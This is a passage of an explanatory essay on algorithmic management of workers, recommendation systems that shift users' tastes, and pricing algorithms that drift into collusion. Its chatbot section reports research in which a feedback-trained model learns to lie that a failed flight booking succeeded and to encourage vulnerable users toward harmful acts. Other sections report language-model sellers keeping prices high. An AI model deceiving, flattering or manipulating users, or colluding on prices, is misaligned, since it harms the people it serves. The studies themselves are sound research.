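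There is more reason to blame the pace of work for injuries in warehouses. A 2024 report by the majority staff of a US Senate committee described an internal Amazon study that linked faster work to more injuries. Amazon replied that the study was flawed and that a later analysis had contradicted it.

Most of the evidence on autonomy and stress comes from surveys. One from Norway, summarised by FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, found that algorithmic management was associated with less autonomy, heavier workloads and more stress. However, employers may be more likely to buy such software for jobs that were already stressful and tightly supervised, and the survey also found that workplace conditions made a large difference.

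*Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) avoided this problem by using experiments. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while either a person or an algorithm supposedly monitored them. Those under the algorithm performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt less free under an algorithm than under a human monitor, but the difference was smaller when the monitoring was meant to help them improve rather than to judge them. These were short tasks and imagined jobs, so the results can't show what happens after a year under such a system. They do suggest that both the recording and how an employer uses the records matter.

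### Who gets to read the record

Shoshana Zuboff, an American social psychologist, had made that point long before there were delivery apps. In *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988), she observed that earlier machinery, such as the steam hammer, replaced muscle but left no record of the work. A computer that controls a machine also records what the machine, and often the worker, has done. She called this second effect "informating", to distinguish it from automating.

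Some of her examples came from pulp mills. Operators had judged the pulp by its look, feel and smell, and knew things about it that their managers did not. When the mills computerised, the operators moved to control rooms and read numbers from screens. They lost the advantage their senses had given them, but they could use the numbers to follow the whole process, including its costs, and to make decisions that had belonged to managers. Managers could use the same numbers to see what each operator had done during the night. Many managers preferred this use, because sharing the information would have meant sharing authority.

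Zuboff studied a drug company where employees used a computer conferencing system for open discussion across departments. The system kept a record of what they wrote, and when they realised that senior managers were reading it, they became guarded or stopped writing. Zuboff later built a theory of "surveillance capitalism" on companies' use of such records outside the workplace.

App companies have mostly kept their records of the work to themselves. The Uber drivers in the British study could check how dynamic pricing had affected their pay only because data protection law entitled them to copies of their trip records, and because researchers and organisers helped to combine them. Showing that the company's share has gone up takes hundreds of these files, since each one covers only a single driver's trips.

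### How workers fight back

Dubarle's objection to his own governing machine was that the players would react and change the game. Drivers and couriers do react, often by giving the software misleading information. In 2019, the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before planes landed. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and a minute or two later the drivers came back online to get the higher rates. *Hands on the Wheel* (Möhlmann and Zalmanson, 2017) found drivers in London and New York discussing similar tactics. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that people delivering for Amazon near Chicago were hanging phones in trees beside a Whole Foods shop, apparently so that the software would place them closest to the shop and offer them the next order.

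These tricks work only while the company fails to notice or thinks them too expensive to prevent. They also tend to help some workers at the expense of others. For example, a courier who hangs a phone in a tree near a shop to appear closest can take orders from couriers who are actually closer.

Strikes are harder to organise when workers have no common workplace, and software can reduce strikers' access to later work. Deliveroo's Italian system let riders with better records book shifts earlier, and took no account of why someone had missed one. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled this unlawful, because riders lost access to work for being ill or on strike. The system could have this effect even if nobody at Deliveroo intended to punish strikers. A manager who knew the riders might have hesitated to apply the same rule.

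Courts have intervened most over dismissal. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's driver deactivations was little more than symbolic. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million after complaints from 171 French drivers. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority found Uber had suspended drivers automatically between 2018 and 2022 without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. EU law already restricted purely automated decisions with serious effects on people.

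Uber said it would appeal. According to Mint's *Uber fined ₹9,226 crore over driver account suspensions without human review*, the company maintains that automatic suspensions were generally short and that software never made a permanent deactivation decision. The regulator disputes the claim about permanent deactivations. Uber also pointed out that it had deactivated only 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021. That is a fair argument about the size of the fine, but it is weak evidence of how much the system influences drivers, because a driver who fears losing her account will behave differently even if she never loses it.

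### The Platform Work Directive

The most ambitious attempt to regulate this is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law must presume that the person is its employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive tells authorities to consider how the platform uses software to organise the work, so a platform can't easily claim that its couriers run their own businesses while an algorithm assigns their orders and disciplines them for refusing.

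Other provisions deal with the software directly:

- Platforms must tell workers what the systems monitor, which main factors go into automated decisions and how much each one counts.
- They may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or use data to predict whether someone will take collective action.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Those who oversee the systems need the authority to override them, and the company may not punish them for using it.
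- A worker can demand an explanation and a review, and must have a written reply within two weeks.
- Platforms must give workers a private channel for talking to one another and to their representatives, and may not monitor it.

The directive allows software to run an evening's work without a person approving each order or fee. Its rules are meant to subject the software to human scrutiny before and after. They apply only to digital labour platforms, so an ordinary warehouse can buy much the same software without being covered.

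The member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and most missed the deadline. Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) counts four that met it, and 444's Hungarian report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the requirements. According to Human Rights Watch, eight governments, including Germany's, had not published a draft by late November. It suspects that some are waiting for the EU to weaken the directive, as employers' groups have asked.

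Some of the late countries already have rules. Spain introduced a presumption of employment in 2021 and Belgium in 2023, according to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*. But passing a law may not be enough. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery company Glovo were employees, yet Glovo, the largest company in the market, kept using self-employed riders even after the 2021 law, according to EUobserver. Simet and Bacciarelli write that the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

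### Software that gives the orders

A delivery app follows procedures that its engineers designed for one kind of work, but an AI agent can take a broader goal, divide it into tasks and hand some of them to other agents or to people. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office in an experiment called Project Vend. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked staff at a partner firm, Andon Labs, to fill the shelves. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. The Andon Labs staff did as Claude asked because the two companies had agreed that they would.

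In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to its R&D Automation Index. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on what those models classify as leading. The company also sells Claude, and so has an interest in its looking capable. Even if the true figure were half as large, the change in six months would be considerable. It would also mean that some highly skilled employees had begun to work as the couriers do, on parts of a job that software had laid out, though with far more freedom to reject the plan.

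This makes it harder to say who organises the work. When the courier gets an order, no person has chosen to send her to that restaurant, and in this narrow sense the software organises her work. But people at the company decided how much a refusal should count against her, and they can change that next week. When the Bologna court objected to Deliveroo's ranking, it ruled against the company. By the test applied earlier to the map company, the employer has control and the software is its tool.

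Software that assigns work moves power upwards within the firm, much as the telegraph did within governments. A dispatcher who knew that a rider had a bad knee could once give her the shorter trips. The software may not record the injury, and the dispatcher may no longer have a job, so the rules set by people at the top are followed more exactly than before. An agent that leads a research project could weaken control from the top, because it works out many of the steps itself and its supervisors may know only the goal and the results. Supervisors at Anthropic can still stop the project or give it to someone else, but that power would matter much less if nobody on the staff could say what the next experiment should be.

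## How far do computers already organise leisure, and do they change tastes?

A video app cannot penalise a bored viewer for putting down her phone the way a delivery company can penalise a courier for refusing an order. It can only offer her something else to watch. If software has power over people's leisure, that power must come from predicting what they will accept or from changing what they like.

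### How a ranking system works

X, the social network formerly called Twitter, released code for its main feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. In the description accompanying a later version, X (2026) explains how the system fills the feed when a user opens the app.

The system first looks up what she has recently liked, replied to and shared, and whom she follows. It then gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and other posts from across X. To find those other posts, it represents her and each post as a list of numbers, and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. Training adjusts the numbers so that a good match means she is likely to respond. The system discards posts that are too old, posts she has already seen and anything from people she has blocked.

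A model adapted from Grok-1, a language model made by the company xAI, then estimates how likely she is to respond to each remaining post in each of fifteen ways, such as liking it, replying to it, lingering over it, following its author, reporting it or blocking its author. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is negative for responses such as blocking, and adds the results. It lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author, so that nobody fills the whole feed, and shows her the posts that score highest.

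X's description does not include the real weights, but suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a block −50. A post about a neighbour's garden has a 20 per cent chance of a like, a 1 per cent chance of a reply and no chance of a block, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A post mocking a politician has an 8 per cent chance of a like, a 5 per cent chance of a reply and a 0.2 per cent chance of a block, so it scores 0.08 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.48. The user sees the post about the politician first, although she is more likely to like the one about the garden. If a reply had a weight of only 2, the garden post would score 0.22 and the politician post 0.08, so she would see the garden post first.

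People at the company can therefore change what millions of users see by changing one number, but they don't decide everything. X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system, so no engineer writes a rule that people who like gardens should see more tomatoes. The model learns such connections from what users have done. Reading the code may not reveal them, and *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, expresses doubt that releasing part of the code will bring much clarity.

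Video and music services work on the same principle but predict other things, such as how long someone will watch a video or whether they will skip a song. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, companies tune their feeds to increase session length, engagement and return visits because they sell users' attention to advertisers.

The system also learns from the user's response, which becomes part of her history. Companies use everyone's responses to improve the predictions, so some users influence what others see, and those who respond most have the most influence. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using simulations and hundreds of human participants. Participants saw ranked lists of news items, clicked on one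 and could then "highlight" it, much as they might like or share a post. Each click moved an item up the list for later participants. In the strongest version of the model, a click with a highlight counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks, and people on the left, in the centre and on the right have separate lists.

People with extreme views highlighted more, so the items they chose rose up the list, and people with more moderate views then clicked on them more often. The experiment on people changed both the reward for highlighting and the separation of the lists at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe or enjoy. A moderate reader may click on a more extreme article only because it is now at the top.

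### How much do recommendations decide?

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites an estimate that over 5 billion people use social media, for an average of more than two hours a day, or about one waking day a week. The estimate comes from a marketing agency's annual report, but even if the average is half an hour too high, social media takes up a large part of the free time of most people with jobs.

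Ten years ago, much of what people saw on social media came from friends. The best recent figures on how this has changed are in an antitrust ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Americans now spend only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram looking at content from friends. They spend most of their Instagram time on Reels, short videos made by strangers and recommended by software. On TikTok, people spend more than 70 per cent of their time on the "For You" page, where an algorithm picks each video based on the user's behaviour.

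These figures come from the companies' own documents and witnesses. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a reason to stress them because it wanted to show that it competed with TikTok and was not a monopoly. The judge agreed that Meta was not a monopoly. Still, the government's lawyers could question the witnesses, which is more scrutiny than most company figures get. YouTube's product chief said in 2018 that recommendations drove more than 70 per cent of viewing time, and Netflix put its share at about 80 per cent in 2015. Outsiders could not check either claim, and both are now old.

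It is also unclear what "drove" means. If a viewer opens Netflix to watch the next episode of a series and finds it at the top of the screen, the company can credit its recommendations, even though she would have searched for the episode otherwise. The TikTok figure is easier to interpret because viewers there usually have no particular video in mind. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes TikTok as "an almost purely algorithm-driven platform".

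The change gives software a larger role. A Facebook user in 2012 more or less chose what could appear in her feed by choosing her friends, and software only ordered the posts. Reels and TikTok draw on videos from all over the world, so the user chooses much less in advance. She can still swipe past a video, but she never sees the list it was chosen from.

### Do people watch as much as they want to?

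In the Meta case, the regulators argued that the company had made its apps worse by replacing friends' content with strangers'. The court disagreed. It found that surveys of users' opinions mainly reflected the tone of media coverage, and that Meta had moved to strangers' videos because consumers preferred them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*. *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case*, a critical post on the blog Pixel Envy, quotes the court's conclusion that Meta was "giving its customers what they want". The post objects that the published ruling blacks out the details of Meta's experiments, which may have measured only how long people stayed.

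The time people spend on an app is a good measure of what they want if they use it as much as they would choose to. Economists can test this by checking whether people will limit their own future use, since someone who is happy with her habits has no reason to pay for a lock on her phone.

In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook advertisements. Everyone installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could also use it to set daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89 per cent did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, compared with people who lacked the feature. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep it for three more weeks.

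For three weeks, the experimenters paid another randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than people who were never offered payment. About a fifth of the reduction therefore outlasted the payments, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit.

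Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, put these results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes out of about two and a half hours a day. These problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. The study also found that people paid little attention to how habits form and were only partly aware of their self-control problems.

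The 31 per cent estimate depends on the model as well as on what people did. The participants were volunteers, and the experimenters guided them in setting their limits, which probably increased the effect. The apps counted as social media included web browsers, so some of the measured use was ordinary browsing. The study also took place early in the Covid pandemic and before short videos had spread to most of these services, so today's figure could well be higher. The estimate rose when Allcott and colleagues adjusted the sample to match the American population.

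People may want to spend less time on the apps and still be better off with them than without them. In the group that received payments, cutting down improved participants' overall well-being by a modest 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Effects on happiness, anxiety and depression were too small to distinguish from chance. A 2025 study in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks found an even smaller improvement, of about 0.05 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues put the yearly cost of overuse to Americans at about $20 billion, whereas estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users start at $50 billion.

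The court was therefore right that people like recommended videos, but wrong if it treated all the time they spend watching as a sign of what they want. A Los Angeles jury took a different view of the business in March 2026, when it found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded a user $6 million. Thousands of similar cases are pending. Negligence does not require intent to harm, and a ranking system can change its users without anyone planning it.

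### How a system can change tastes by accident

Suppose a video service has two kinds of item. Balanced items cover many subjects, and users click on them half the time. Narrow items concern one subject, such as a single celebrity's feuds, and users at first click on them only 40 per cent of the time. But each time a user sees a narrow item, she has a 30 per cent chance of getting hooked, and from then on she clicks on them 90 per cent of the time.

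If the service shows only balanced items, it gets an average of 0.5 clicks per user in each round. If it shows only narrow ones, it gets 0.4 in the first round. By the second, 30 per cent of users have changed, so the average is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. By the third, 51 per cent have changed and the average is about 0.66. After ten rounds, nearly all users have changed.

| Rounds counted | Expected clicks, balanced items | Expected clicks, narrow items |
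|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 16.3 |

A system rewarded for the next click picks the balanced items, while one rewarded for total clicks over twenty rounds, or even three, picks the narrow ones. No engineer has told either system to change anybody's tastes. The second system doesn't need a concept of taste; it only has to discover by trial and error that certain sequences of items lead to more clicks.

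A company might have a good reason to reward a recommendation system for total engagement over time. Misleading headlines attract clicks but annoy people later, so a system that counts later visits should show fewer of them. However, the same reward also favours items that make users easier to please.

Rewarding a system only for the next click doesn't remove the problem either, because a new system has to try things out to learn what people like. If it tests one narrow item on each user, it will hook 30 per cent of them. For those users, narrow items really are then the best way to get the next click, so the system will keep recommending them, and its records will look as if the test had only revealed what these users like.

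Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated a more elaborate version of this. Their simulated users' tastes changed over time, depending on what they expected the system to offer. Users with certain tastes made more predictable choices, so a system could get more engagement from them. The researchers trained one system to maximise the next response and another to maximise responses over all ten rounds.

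The long-term system scored 7.49 for engagement, against 5.71 for the short-term system. It did so by moving users away from their original tastes and towards a single region where they were easy to serve. The short-term system also moved them, but less. When Carroll and colleagues valued the same recommendations by users' original tastes, the short-term system scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08, which means that the items that ended up getting the long-term system its best results were, on balance, worth nothing by those tastes.

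That doesn't prove that the change was bad. People's tastes change anyway, and someone who has come to love chess videos hasn't been harmed just because she used to find them dull. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared the changes with how tastes would drift if the system recommended items at random. They then trained a long-term system whose reward also depended on how much users would have valued its choices with their original tastes, and with tastes that had drifted in this way. Judged by the original tastes, its score rose from −0.08 to 6.21. But engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 per cent, which few companies would accept without pressure from a law or a scandal.

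These users were simulated, though, and the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a system could gain by changing people. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of harmful influence on preferences in practice "has yet to be measured".

The field evidence is less direct. The experiment with payments shows that using these apps now affects how much people want to use them later, which is one kind of change in taste. But it concerns how much people use the apps, not what they watch, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ranking from that of the videos or of having friends on the app. In a large experiment at Spotify, reported by Holtz and colleagues in 2020, personalised recommendations led people to play nearly 30 per cent more podcasts, while the variety in what each person played fell by more than a tenth. Recommendations can therefore narrow what people listen to, but to show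 that they had narrowed people's tastes, the researchers would have had to remove them and see whether listeners still chose the narrower range.

### Chatbots that learn from a thumbs-up

A video service can only choose among existing videos, but a language model can write whatever gets the best response from a particular person. Chatbot companies often let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which gives them free training data.

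Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model would learn from users' feedback. They started with a small language model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and used other language models to play the users. After each batch of conversations, they trained the model towards replies that earned approval and away from those that did not.

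In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure but tended to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentioned an error. The chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. The researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful step to enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards, an arrangement the researchers admit was unrealistic.

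Their most worrying result came from conversations in which simulated users wanted help with personal problems. Most users approved of sensible advice, but 2 per cent approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do what they were already tempted to do, such as taking drugs. These users were described in the text as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving the other 98 per cent sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

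This is personalisation working as designed, since the model could get the most approval only by treating the two groups differently. It is also hard to detect. The model scored about the same before and after this training on standard tests for flattery and offensive language, probably because those tests contained nothing resembling the vulnerable users.

The obvious remedies worked badly. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about its failures but learned to discourage users from travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce harm in conversations about personal problems.

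The model sometimes wrote out its reasoning before it replied, and this reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as best for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so we can't tell from it whether the model intended to manipulate anyone, though the engineers hadn't asked it to.

No real person took part, partly because it would be unethical to train a model to encourage real drug users. The models were small by current standards, though larger ones in the same study behaved similarly. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human raters' judgements made a model better at convincing them that its wrong answers were right. There has also been at least one incident in ordinary use, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company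 later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

In that case, people noticed because the flattery was obvious and almost everyone received it. A model that misbehaved with only one user in fifty would attract far fewer complaints, and they would come from the people it had learned to please.

### Can't people just leave?

The main objection to this is that users are not passive. They pick up new tastes on purpose, as when someone watches opera for a month to understand what her mother sees in it. They also tell the system what they dislike. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, an earlier ranking formula that Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to responses such as "not interested", so users could improve their feeds with a little effort. If a service annoys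 them enough, they can leave.

The worked example changes considerably if users can leave. Suppose each narrow item has a one-in-twenty chance of driving the user away for good, and balanced items drive nobody away. The narrow policy then gets about 10.1 clicks over twenty rounds instead of 16.3, hardly more than the balanced one. With a one-in-ten chance it gets only 6.6, so a system rewarded for total clicks would not change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues gave their simulated users no way to quit, so their long-term system never faced this risk.

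But people leave when they are dissatisfied, and a user who is hooked on narrow items gets what she now likes. If the one-in-twenty chance of leaving applies only until she is hooked, the narrow policy gets about 14.2 clicks, far more than the alternative. The threat of leaving therefore protects people from bad recommendations much better than from a change in their standards.

According to Weil's *FTC Loses Challenge to Meta's Instagram and WhatsApp Deals* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Meta case, the evidence persuaded the court that people turn to YouTube and TikTok when Facebook or Instagram is unavailable. Having these alternatives limits Meta's power over its users. It limits the power of ranking systems in general much less, because those services also recommend videos and earn more when people watch for longer.

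Some users would prefer that a social media platform did not exist, yet it makes sense for each of them to stay as long as their friends are there. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Bursztyn and others (2025), which found that social media seems to benefit its users, but that the benefit becomes a loss once one counts the harm to people who stay off it, such as feeling left out.

Choosing one's own tastes may also protect people less than it seems to. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users chose their own tastes. The simulation borrowed an economic theory in which people adopt tastes that will serve them well, given what they expect to be available, much as a man in a village with one pub may teach himself to like its beer. The long-term system changed users' tastes by changing what they expected to see.

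Nobody yet knows how often this happens to real people, but a platform could find out. It could randomly assign users to either a feed that rewards long-term engagement or a feed in random order and, after a year, let both groups choose from the same unranked list. If the groups chose differently, the feed would have changed what they like. Platforms have the users and records to run this test. Independent researchers mostly lack these, and Allcott and colleagues suggest that the law could require platforms to share their data with them.

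## How far do algorithms set prices and move money?

Software often decides what an online shop charges, as well as which products it lists first. Amazon lets sellers look up the current and past prices of any product automatically, so a small shop can track its rivals' prices all day without paying anyone to do it. By 2015, more than a third of the sellers of some 1,600 bestselling items on Amazon had automated their prices.

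The simplest pricing programs follow a rule, such as charging a penny less than the cheapest rival, within limits the seller sets. Others use past sales to estimate how many customers a higher price would drive away, and adjust the estimate as demand and rivals' prices change.

Even simple rules can produce a price that nobody chose. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for *The Making of a Fly*, a biology textbook. One seller's program set its price at about 99.8 per cent of the second seller's, while the second seller's program set its price at about 127 per cent of the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book reached nearly $24 million before somebody stepped in.

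That mistake was easy to spot and probably cost no customer anything. Economists worry more about programs that settle on prices only somewhat too high, because customers will pay them.

### Two programs and fifteen prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products, each costing 1 to make. In every round, each firm's program picks one of fifteen prices without knowing what the other will pick. If both firms charge the competitive price of about 1.47, neither could earn more in that round by changing its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

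The study's demand formula gives these profits per round for every 100 potential customers:

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

Both firms do well at 1.92, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Human cartels deal with this by agreeing on a price and threatening anyone who breaks the agreement. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to co-operate or given them the demand formula.

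The programs learned by Q-learning. Each program kept a table with an entry for every price it could charge after every possible pair of prices in the previous round, 3,375 entries in all. Each entry was an estimate of the total profit from charging that price now and the best prices afterwards, with profits counting 5 per cent less for each round of delay. At first the program picked prices at random, but over time it more often picked the price with the highest entry.

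After each round, the program updates the entry it has just used. In the study's main example, the new entry is 85 per cent of the old one plus 15 per cent of a fresh estimate. That estimate is the profit just earned plus 95 per cent of the highest entry for the situation the program now faces.

Suppose both firms have been charging 1.92, and one program's entry for cutting to 1.66 is 670. It tries the cut and earns 41, more than the usual 34. But the rival tends to respond with low prices of its own, so the best entry for the next round is only 640. The updated entry is 0.85 × 670 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 640), or about 667, which is lower than before. Charging 1.92 forever would be worth about 675, so after enough trials like this the program stops cutting its price.

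The programs' profits ended up 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, depending on how they learned and experimented. In the main example the figure was 85 per cent, and it fell to 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

To find out what was keeping prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both programs were charging 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profits by 3 to 4 per cent on average. Programs that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a cut, charged close to the competitive price.

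At typical settings, this learning took about 850,000 rounds, or 97 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also points out that there is no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

### Do the programs really punish each other?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. When they instead forced one program to raise its price, its rival responded in much the same way, cutting its own price and then restoring it, although a cartel would have no reason to punish a member for charging more. Nine out of ten pairs returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

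They also calculated the best way to cheat against each trained program. Cutting the price for a single round usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best strategy would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. In their account, prices stay high because the programs never learn that undercutting can be profitable. Calvano and colleagues had found that in about half of their pairs neither program could have earned more by changing its strategy, so the results differ on how well the programs had learned. Differences in training may explain part of this.

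Customers pay the same whichever account is right, but the remedy may differ. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately and stopped them from learning further, the excess of prices over the competitive level fell by 80 per cent. Separating programs that trained together might therefore help, at least for a while. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired programs but let them keep learning, the programs raised their prices again after tens of thousands of rounds.

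### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examined what happened to stations' margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. Stations don't announce that they have bought such software, so the study used sudden changes in how each one set its prices as signs of adoption.

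In the 2020 working paper by Assad and her co-authors, adopting the software raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. Software that was merely better at predicting demand should also have helped stations with no rival nearby. Where exactly two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 per cent if both did.

A struggling station might buy the software because its margins are already changing. The researchers tried to avoid this problem by using adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions at any one station. They may still have misjudged which stations adopted, and they can't tell from price records what the programs had learned. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". The study remains the best evidence that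 something like the simulated result happens to real customers.

### Language models as shopkeepers

Language models are already trained, so they don't need 850,000 rounds of practice. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in a market like Calvano's. In each of 300 rounds, each model received up to 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention co-operating with the competitor.

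Prices rose well above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. When the instructions repeated that the model should not undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. When they mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales, prices averaged 1.69. Fish and colleagues gave the first set of instructions to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, and the average price was 1.79, so the problem remained after two years of progress in AI.

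The researchers also replaced some of the models' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The models then charged about 0.04 more, which suggests that concern about price wars helps to keep prices up. It can't be the whole explanation, since the effect was small and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned price wars. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said it would not, so a shopkeeper would learn little by asking.

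Two similar sellers with unchanging costs can easily co-ordinate their prices. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that prices were 22 per cent above the competitive level when the models were alike, but only 10 per cent above it when one was more patient and 7 per cent when one had more data. Adding competitors broke up the high prices, but using a larger model against a smaller one did not, because one led and the other followed.

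*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that the outcome also depends on how a firm connects the model to its shop. Models that set a price every round from a full record of both firms' prices kept prices high, while those that drew up a plan every 25 rounds from a summary of their own results moved towards competitive prices. The second arrangement is much cheaper to run, so a manager trying only to cut the firm's computing bill could end up lowering prices for its customers.

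### The landlords' software

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to competing American landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that the software used those landlords' private information and had features that limited rent reductions. They also alleged that RealPage held meetings where competing property managers shared such information, so people may have done some of the co-ordinating themselves.

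RealPage settled with the Justice Department. Nelson reports in *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software* that the company must stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents, and may train its models only on private data at least twelve months old. It must also change the features that limited rent reductions and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing. A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*), but North Carolina is still pursuing its own case.

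In a separate class action brought by renters, a federal judge in Tennessee approved settlements on 15 October 2026 under which 41 landlords and property managers will pay $359.9 million. IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?* reports that about $222 million will be left for renters after legal costs but before administration costs. The formula for dividing the money assumes overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market, but these are estimates that no trial has tested. The landlords deny wrongdoing, the claims against RealPage continue, and the court has not ruled on whether anyone broke the law.

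State legislatures passed laws on pricing algorithms without waiting for a verdict. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from setting rents with software that gathers data from several owners and recommends what to charge. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits businesses in every industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from pressuring others into adopting the prices it recommends. New York also requires shops to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

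These laws deal with shared software and personal data. They would do little about two shops that each bought a separate learning program, never spoke to each other and both ended up charging 1.79.

### Five seconds in May

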